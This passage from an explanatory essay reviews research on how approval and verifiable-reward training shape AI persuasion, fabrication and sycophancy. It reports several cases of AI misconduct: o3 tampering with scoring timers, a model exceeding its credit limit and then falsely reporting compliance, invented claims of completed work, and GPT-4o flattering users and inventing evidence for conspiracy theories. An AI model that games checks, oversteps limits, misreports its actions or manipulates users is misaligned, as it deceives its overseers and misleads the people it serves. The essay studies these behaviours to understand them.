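Steyvers's results provide some evidence of indifference in this sense. The models' internal probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful, but their ordinary explanations left it out. However, the researchers asked the models to explain answers already chosen, which probably discouraged them from expressing doubt. A model trained only to predict text might also have sounded too sure, but Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 models without RLHF used more hedges than strong phrases,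 while the version with RLHF did the reverse. The versions may have differed in other ways, but this pattern is what one would expect if training on approval had removed expressions of doubt.

Users cannot easily tell indifference from honest error. In Jones's first experiment, students judged fairly well how often the adviser had been wrong. When asked why, those whose adviser had always been wrong rated accidental error and deliberate instruction to mislead as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The adviser had been deliberately instructed to mislead, but the students could not see that from the conversation.

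## Arguing equally well for true and false claims

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that had always been right before shifted students' confidence on the last question by about 45 points towards whichever answer it defended. Among the 24 students who heard it defend a wrong answer, the shift was about 46 points.

If a system persuades people of false claims as effectively as true ones, as results like this suggest, its persuasiveness does not depend on whether its claims are true. A critic of approval training would add that such a system must be indifferent to reasons, since it can persuade just as well without them.

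### What equal persuasion leaves open

Persuasion depends on the audience as well as the speaker. Suppose two people tell a stranger what the council charges for a street-trading licence, one having looked up the fee and the other having made up a figure. The stranger can't check, so both are equally persuasive, although only one of them cared what the fee was. Equal persuasion shows that an audience can't tell true from false on some subject, but not how the speaker chose those words.

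Being able to argue both sides well does not show indifference to reasons. A barrister may prosecute one week and defend the next, equally well. Her client decides which side she argues, and professional rules forbid her to invent evidence for either. A debating coach can teach the case for and against a motion and still vote for the side he believes in.

Three things therefore need separate evidence: whether a system can argue either side, how it picks a side, and whether its methods change with the side. The ability to argue either side is harmless in itself, and useful to anyone who wants to hear the best case against their own opinion. Klenk's criterion depends more on how a system picks a side and whether it invents things when the facts are against it. Most experiments measure the ability well but reveal little about how a system picks a side, because the researchers pick it.

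### One model on both sides of a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random, and the participant rated their belief again. An automatic check against the web classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and only 2 per cent as true, so a chatbot arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

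The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second and third used the standard version. In the first two, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
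|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model moved people about as far towards believing a conspiracy theory as away from it. In the second, one participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after GPT-4o argued for the theory. The researchers then told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have used false information, and had them talk to another copy of GPT-4o that corrected its claims. After this, the participant's confidence fell to 10 per cent.

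Truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. Arguments for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

In the second experiment, false claims were five times as common when GPT-4o argued for a theory as when it argued against one. It relied on facts when they helped its case and often made things up when they did not. But the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence on both sides, so the result shows how the model behaves when its instructions put persuasion above truth, not when a user simply asks whether a theory is true.

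The third experiment imposed rules closer to a barrister's, and the two sides were no longer equally persuasive. The effect of arguing for a theory fell by about two-thirds, while the effect of arguing against one barely changed. Part of the reason is that the model didn't try to defend the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations. In those conversations it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts, and participants' belief fell by 14.4 points on average.

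When the model did defend the theory, its effect was 64 per cent as large as that of the standard version, which had no accuracy rule. Costello and colleagues compare its technique to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The model could pick suggestive facts, leave out context, or arrange true claims to imply a false conclusion. Gorin's doctor did the same with an accurate survival rate, and checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch either of them.

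GPT-4o was equally persuasive for true and false claims when it was allowed to lie, but once it had to be accurate, its persuasiveness depended partly on whether the claim was true. The equal results in the first two experiments therefore reflect the permission to lie as well as the model itself.

Participants' ratings are more troubling for approval training. In the first experiment, they rated the model that argued for the theory higher than the one that argued against it, both on new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and on argument strength (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). They also found it more collaborative, and the second experiment gave similar results. Training on these ratings would reward the conversations that contained more falsehoods. However, participants had picked theories they half believed, so the model arguing against a theory had to contradict them. They also gave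 their ratings before anyone had corrected the false claims.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four other models and wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When a model argued against the theory, the percentage of people who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When a model argued for it, the percentage rose by at most 8.8 points, and that rise might be due to chance. Private belief moved about equally in both directions, which suggests that people are more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they come to believe.

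### A quiz with money at stake

Questions with known answers allow a cleaner comparison of arguments for true and false claims. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for right answers to a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person who earned a bonus for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer them to the right or wrong answer.

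Quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended 88.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 45.7 per cent when it was wrong. Many would have chosen the right answer without any persuasion, since people working alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right, so the change from that baseline is a better measure of Claude's influence. Claude raised accuracy to 82.4 per cent when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1 per cent when it argued for wrong ones.

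Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it argued for falsehood and raised it by 12.2 when it argued for the truth, but accuracy that starts at 70 per cent has more room to fall than to rise. Comparing odds allows for this. People working alone gave about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one, compared with about 4.7 when Claude argued for the truth and about 1.2 when it argued for falsehood. Claude roughly doubled the odds of a right answer in one case and halved them in the other, so it was about equally persuasive on both sides. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 started from a higher baseline and changed the odds by a larger factor when it argued for falsehood than when it argued for the truth.

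The human persuaders were also equally effective in both directions, raising accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for correct answers and lowering it by 7.8 points when they argued for incorrect ones. This doesn't show that they had no regard for truth in the rest of their lives, because the researchers had told them which answer to defend and paid them for success.

Quiz takers learned to resist Claude's wrong advice. The rate at which they followed it fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while the rate for right advice showed no clear decline. After staying at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer that Claude had argued against, quiz takers followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. In a related finding from Jones's team, truth had an advantage only when participants were already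 very confident of their answer.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

In these trials, the instructions produced the persuasion. Training can also produce it, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how that affects accuracy. The study, published in *Science* in December 2025, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Political opinions are seldom simply true or false, so the researchers could not compare true conclusions with false ones and instead checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made.

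They fitted a reward model to 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Shapira's team used the same kind of selection to study agreement, but scored replies on approval rather than persuasion. With two open models, selecting for persuasion added 2.32 points to the average change in opinion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller model's effect on opinion rose from about 6 points to 9.

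This procedure meets Klenk's criterion almost by design, because it picks each reply only for its predicted effect. It reduced accuracy slightly, but other changes to the models reduced it more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had retrained the model in between by methods it has not fully published, so the comparison cannot show whether human ratings caused these differences.

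The models persuaded mainly by making a lot of factual claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But when the March 2025 version was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

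The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no detectable effect on persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. False claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims quickly, which is closer to what Frankfurt calls bullshit than to lying.

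Training on persuasive material does not always reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the study, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness did not change significantly. Accuracy fell when they instead selected replies by their predicted persuasive effect.

### Whether expert humans do any better

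Human experts would be a useful contrast if they persuaded mainly by being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the political positions they expected to argue most persuasively and researched them for about eight paid hours. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and professional fundraisers shifted them by 6.9. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the fundraisers.

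The debaters chose their positions for persuasiveness, much as Gorin's politician chose her platform, but few people would call them manipulators for doing so in a competition.

The AI systems' lead seems to have come from how much they said. They wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length and speed, they made about 12 claims, and their lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Across the conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims.

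People were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If raters share this weakness, their approval will reward replies with many claims, whether or not the claims are true. But the number of claims also predicted how persuasive the human persuaders were, so the weakness is in the listeners, and chatbots differ from people mainly in how fast they can exploit it.

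In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 also raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

*Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI was much less effective at talking people out of conspiracy theories when it was told not to use evidence or reasoned counterargument. Shorter conversations with about a third fewer claims worked roughly as well as the originals, so the number of claims may matter less here than in politics. People were responding to what looked like reasons. Taken with Costello's experiments, this suggests that invented evidence can persuade nearly as well as real evidence when nobody is there to challenge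 it.

### When an opponent can answer

Some researchers hope to use AI debate to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models defend opposing answers, and a judge who knows less decides between them. The method relies on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested this with questions about texts that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after reading debates and 60 per cent of the time without help, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion.

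The researchers also made the models more persuasive, partly by generating several arguments and keeping the best. As the debaters got better at winning, judges became more accurate. When a single adviser faced the judge alone, the same kind of selection made judges less accurate, because the adviser improved most at defending wrong answers. The researchers suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones. If so, approval training had given the models an advantage in arguing for true claims, and selection for persuasiveness reduced it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested separately.

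Debate also helped with questions people have strong opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate between two AI systems, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after they talked to a single AI adviser. Among those with mainstream views, the single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent.

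An opponent can point out that a statistic is invented or that a true fact is missing its context, which most listeners cannot do for themselves. GPT-4o's corrections did something similar for Costello's participants, but a chatbot has no opponent in ordinary use.

Raters usually have no such help either, because neither reply in a standard comparison is written in response to the other, so if one cites an invented study, the other will not point it out.

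### What decides which side a model argues

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose which side to argue. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on moral dilemmas and contentious questions, and kept 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, described as likely to hold the opposite view, and asked which position it preferred to defend.

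The researchers had asked the models to persuade someone, and the models tended to choose the judge's presumed view over their own earlier one. This looks like choosing a position for its effect, but a human debater given that task might well do the same.

The models were nonetheless more persuasive when they defended the views they had given earlier. This fits the idea that arguing against one's own position is a disadvantage, but the judge was another language model, which might simply have shared their opinions. In direct comparisons, a different AI judge preferred the arguments that models made against their earlier views, particularly for clarity and relevance. A developer who rewarded well-made arguments could therefore reward a model for defending claims it would otherwise reject.

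### Two systems with the same skill

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, can each move people 12 points towards any answer they are told to defend. 200 users ask them questions without telling them what to argue. Half lean towards the answer that the evidence supports and half towards the other one. A defends the better-supported answer 90 per cent of the time, regardless of what the user thinks, while B defends the answer the user leans towards just as often, regardless of the evidence.

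| Result | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when told to defend a true answer | 12 points | 12 points |
| Change in belief when told to defend a false answer | 12 points | 12 points |
| Defends the better-supported answer to users who favour it | 90% | 90% |
| Defends the better-supported answer to users who reject it | 90% | 10% |
| Average movement towards the better-supported answer | 9.6 points | 0 points |

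A and B would get identical results in Costello's first two experiments and Liu's quiz. On average, B leaves its users no closer to the truth, because gains in accuracy among those who were right are offset by losses among those who were wrong.

To distinguish a system that follows the evidence (A) from one that follows the user's opinion (B), researchers would have to let the system choose which side to argue. Changing only what the user seemed to believe would usually make B switch sides but not A, while reversing only the evidence would usually make A switch but not B. This applies the counterfactual test to the system's choice of side. If a system behaved like B, that would be good evidence of indifference to reasons, because it would be choosing what to say based on how the user would receive it.

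Researchers would also have to check how a system argues. It might choose the right side and still defend it with invented statistics because they persuade people. Researchers could give the system a true conclusion with little available evidence and see whether it admitted that the case was weak or made up evidence. A system that invented evidence as readily for true conclusions as for false ones would be indifferent to reasons, even if its users ended up believing only true things.

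Costello's fourth experiment comes closest to showing such defaults in real models, because one model usually did not follow its instructions. The models were told to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always tried, and raised participants' belief by 23.2, 16.1 and 20.9 points respectively. Between 41 and 89 per cent of their claims supporting the theories were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried in only 21 per cent of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. Participants' belief fell by 14.0 points, and 3.6 per cent of the model's claims were false.

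GPT-5.2 may have been able to argue for the theories as well as the others did, but its training had given it a default that usually overrode the instruction. A developer that uses approval in training, as OpenAI does, can therefore still build in such a default. The experiment did not include open questions, so the willingness of the other three models does not show that they would promote conspiracy theories unprompted. They might have answered such questions accurately.

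## Fabricated claims from models rewarded for checkable answers

In Costello's first two experiments, GPT-4o invented evidence after the researchers told it to persuade people and allowed it to make things up. Chatbots also invent facts without being asked to persuade anyone. Approval training may contribute to this, because raters tend to miss errors in replies that sound assertive. But models also invent things after training on verifiable reward, where a program checks the answer and no rater reads the reply. If this training is enough to produce fabrication, approval training is not the only cause.

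### What an automatic check sees

Developers start with questions that have known answers or programming tasks that come with tests. The model attempts each one several times, usually reasoning at length before it answers. A program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against the tests, and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm makes the passing attempts more probable.

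Suppose a model is asked how many breakfasts the van must sell each day to cover fixed costs of £150 at a profit of £2 each. One reply divides 150 by 2 and gets 75. Another cites a nonexistent survey of mobile caterers and also gives 75. Both score 1. The check is reliable for the number but doesn't cover anything else, including the explanation and any claim about work the model did on the way, such as looking up local prices. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that a right-or-wrong reward credits a correct final answer even when the reasoning shown did not produce it. It adds that developers have not documented the reward functions of the leading reasoning models.

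A check can also fail to measure what it is supposed to. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, asked OpenAI's model o3 to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run. Shapira and colleagues would call this a badly specified reward rather than a bias that comes from raters.

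### The rise in invented facts with o3

OpenAI (2025) published METR's finding in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the document reporting their safety tests. The card also contains the best-known evidence of fabrication in reasoning models. OpenAI tested the two models and their predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and SimpleQA, about 4,000 short factual questions. It reported the share of correct answers and the rate at which each model "hallucinated", or made something up. The rows for unanswered questions and net score below are calculated from those figures, on the assumption that both are shares of all questions.

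| Percentage of questions | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: right | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA: invented | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| PersonQA: unanswered | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| PersonQA: right minus invented | +31 | +26 | −12 |
| SimpleQA: right | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA: invented | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| SimpleQA: unanswered | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| SimpleQA: right minus invented | +3 | −2 | −59 |

OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini is that smaller models know less about the world. It says o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims and more false ones. The PersonQA figures fit the explanation for o3, which attempted 29 more of every 100 questions than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. o3 would rank above o1 on a test that counts only right answers, but below it if wrong answers were subtracted.

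We cannot tell from these numbers whether verifiable reward caused the change. OpenAI also trained o1 to reason through reinforcement learning, so the comparison is between two models of the same family. OpenAI did not report in the card how much of either model's reward came from automatic checks, and it wrote that more research was needed.

Some of o3's fabrications were about its own actions. Transluce, a research lab, studied cases in which an early version of o3 claimed to have done things it had not done. In one, it claimed to have a laptop. OpenAI's card describes a related test by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI models. A model had 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and instructions not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. Apollo had strongly pushed the model towards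 its goal, so the test shows that such false reports can happen but doesn't measure how often.

The laptop is harder to explain than the credits. The claim might have helped the model if the user believed it, but the model may also have been improvising. A person given the same task might truthfully mention a laptop or an afternoon's work, and a model that learned from human writing can supply the same details. Or part of the training may have used AI judges with rubrics, and replies claiming more work may have scored better because the judge could not tell whether the work had happened. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without seeing the reward functions.

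### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a general explanation of fabricated claims that does not depend on human raters or deceit. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 25 per cent chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average by guessing and 0 by leaving a blank, so the student should guess. The same holds for any chance above zero.

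If each wrong answer costs $k$ points, a guess is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times k$$

which is zero when $k$ is one third. With a larger penalty, admitting ignorance is the better choice. In general, if an examiner wants answers only from candidates who are more than $t$ sure, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$. That gives 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75 per cent case, but their formula gives 3.)

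Two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always guesses and gets, on average, 70 right and 30 wrong, while the other says "I don't know" 40 times and gets 60 right and none wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
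| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

Under ordinary scoring, the model that tells its users 30 false things is the better one.

The same arithmetic applies during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses GRPO, an algorithm in which the model answers each question several times and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose that four of eight attempts say "I don't know" and four guess, one of them correctly. If only a correct answer earns a point, the average score is 0.125. The lucky guess scores 0.875 above average, and the other seven answers score 0.125 below it. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages a false answer, and on balance it makes guessing more common. If a wrong answer lost one third of a point, guessing as a whole would gain nothing, although training would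 still reinforce the lucky guess.

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on public tests. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains fabrications. They want test makers to state a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how sure it needs to be before it answers. They think adding a few hallucination tests would not be enough, because developers would still compete on the others.

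Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and under their explanation, benchmark designers bear much of the responsibility. A developer can choose how to score answers in its own training, however a leaderboard scores them. But a model trained to admit ignorance would look worse on nine of those ten tests, which would hurt the company selling it.

Their theory also traces some fabrication to pretraining, before any reward. A model learning to predict text can't work out arbitrary facts such as birthdays from patterns. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect it to get at least a fifth of such questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training may remove these errors or preserve them. They cite work in which RLHF, which trains models on human approval, reduced some of them, including common misconceptions.

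### Experiments on "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training on verifiable reward makes models less willing to admit ignorance. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer or an unjustified "I don't know" scored 0. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

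The researchers then tested the models on unsolvable problems. One was adapted from a puzzle in which someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 and gives the average of the rest. They removed the detail that the list starts from 1, which left too little information to solve the puzzle. A model with the standard training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

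On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" 30 per cent of the time before training and 8 per cent afterwards. The other three models also became much less likely to decline. Two of the four were base models, which had not gone through the usual training as assistants, so these results are the best evidence that the effect does not depend on human approval. However, the starting rates were low, and declining an impossible maths problem is only one kind of honesty.

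The loss was easy to repair. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarded only "I don't know" on those, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99 per cent of unanswerable factual questions, although it was trained only on maths. Its accuracy on solvable school-level problems fell from 90 to 85 per cent, which suggests that it became a little too likely to decline. The smallest model hardly changed until 30 per cent of its training problems were unanswerable.

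Larger models show a similar pattern. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions that lacked information, rested on false premises or had no known answer. Models with extra training in reasoning were on average 24 per cent worse at declining to answer, even in maths and science.

Developers can also reward a model directly for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for this cut wrong answers substantially without much harm to performance, particularly in larger models. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a small model a fixed reward for "I don't know" and a larger one for a correct answer to a school maths problem. The model was right about 70 per cent of the time when it answered, so "I don't know" earned more on average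 once its reward exceeded about 70 per cent of the reward for a correct answer. When the reward was well above that level, the model stopped answering almost all the problems.

In another of their experiments, models were asked whether short Python programs were correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input on which the program failed, and a checker confirmed it. A model that answered "correct" received the reward without a check, because tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. A model could therefore always earn that reward by calling a buggy program correct. One of the models found a valid failing input in about 73 per cent of its attempts, so looking for bugs was worthwhile for it only if the reward for a valid input was at least 1.36 times the reward for answering "correct".

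This rule predicted most of the results. In seven sets of runs, no model ended up bluffing when the honest attempt was worth more at the start. But when it was worth three times as much, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

Bottman and Oblomkov also compared a real checker with a lottery that gave rewards at random, at the model's initial success rate. The task was a set of logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given rules, and an honest attempt initially earned slightly less reward than a bluff. All four runs with the checker shifted towards bluffing at first but recovered to end 68 to 85 per cent honest, while honesty collapsed in all four runs with the lottery. The average reward was the same in both conditions at first, but only the checker gave more as the model's proofs improved, so the link between reward and truth made the difference. Raters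 who cannot check a claim are closer to the lottery, though their choices are not random and may favour whatever sounds better.

Approval can also teach models to admit ignorance. *KARL* (2026) describes methods that train models on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply declines to answer instead of inventing something. These methods work, but they require preparing many suitable pairs.

### Newer models

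Some independent testers now penalise wrong answers. The company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a test of about 6,000 factual questions that gives 1 point for a right answer, takes 1 away for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. This rate is easy to misread. A model that got 90 out of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong would have a rate of 100 per cent, while one that got 5 right and 1 wrong and declined the rest would have a rate of about 1 per cent. In an earlier copy of the results, the lowest rate, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, so a low rate may just mean that a model seldom answers.

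Read correctly, the rate is still evidence about guessing. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by the newsletter writer karozieminski, reports a rate of 86 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, compared with 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 for Claude Opus 4.7. When GPT-5.5 failed to give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. In a more recent copy of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. Such a wide range among leading models from the same year suggests that guessing is not an inevitable result of modern training.

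The trade-off seen in o3 in 2025 persists. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, giving more right answers but also more wrong ones, and that its net score is slightly lower. However, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty among the model's core training objectives, including not guessing when confidence is low.

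False reports of finished work may be getting rarer too. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks for its coding agent, and that GPT-6 Astra fabricated completed work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

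### Error, indifference or something else

Some invented claims are mistakes and don't show that a model disregards evidence. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model reads text in chunks rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. A reasoning model that spelled out the word got the right answer, 1.

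Other cases look less innocent because the models had the relevant information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but still don't report this in their answers. In the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple detector to a model's internal activity before training, and it could still read the true answer after the model had collapsed into bluffing. The reward had made the information irrelevant to the models' answers. This is roughly what Frankfurt meant by indifference to truth, and it arose without any rater.

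The models are not necessarily manipulating anyone, since on Klenk's account the influence must also aim at an effect on a person. Users may well believe the invented survey about mobile caterers, but that is not why it persisted through training. This changes if an AI judge also marks the explanation, because a bluff can then earn reward by convincing the judge. Kalai and colleagues point out that tests marked by language models may sometimes score a wrong bluff as correct.

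Commercial chatbots have usually been trained on both human approval and checkable answers, so it is seldom clear which kind of training led a finished product to invent a fact. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train copies of one base model on approval alone, on checkable answers alone, and on both, then count the invented claims in each. Flattery is easier to trace to approval training, since checking for right answers doesn't reward a model for agreeing with a user who is wrong.

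Checking answers also has an advantage over human ratings, because a charming response with a wrong number still fails. But the check doesn't reward the chatbot for showing the user why a number is right. A chatbot trained only this way might reliably tell the van's owner to sell 75 breakfasts a day, but could still cite a survey that never took place when the owner asked why.

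## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o suddenly began flattering people. It was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Checking a chatbot's answers for correctness does not reward flattery, so its sudden appearance suggests that something else in the training changed. OpenAI partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

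### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users began complaining at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

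Other replies were more disturbing. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article citing Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and described this as "manipulation" rather than "refinement."

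OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring the update. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the first as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison 2025).

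In the longer account, OpenAI says that the problem went beyond compliments. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### What OpenAI says changed in training

In its first account, OpenAI explains little about the mechanism. It writes that it had adjusted the model's default personality and "focused too much on short-term feedback", without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

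The second account is more specific. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift. It does not say what the primary signal consists of or how much weight each signal had.

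An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid reply about the breakfast van 1 point above the flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points below. The developer takes a weighted sum of the two scores. The last column assumes that the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and that training is as strong as in the earlier van example.

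| Weight of the primary signal | Weight of the thumbs signal | Candid reply's lead, in points | Candid replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +0.50 | 92% |
| 60% | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | −0.25 | 22% |

The two signals score the replies identically in every row, and in the last row the primary signal still has as much weight as the thumbs. A developer who checked only whether the thumbs data was useful could miss the problem, because the data often is useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

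The two accounts also differ slightly. The first describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second says the April update introduced an additional signal. Thumbs data therefore probably influenced earlier versions in some form.

### What the tests showed and why the launch went ahead

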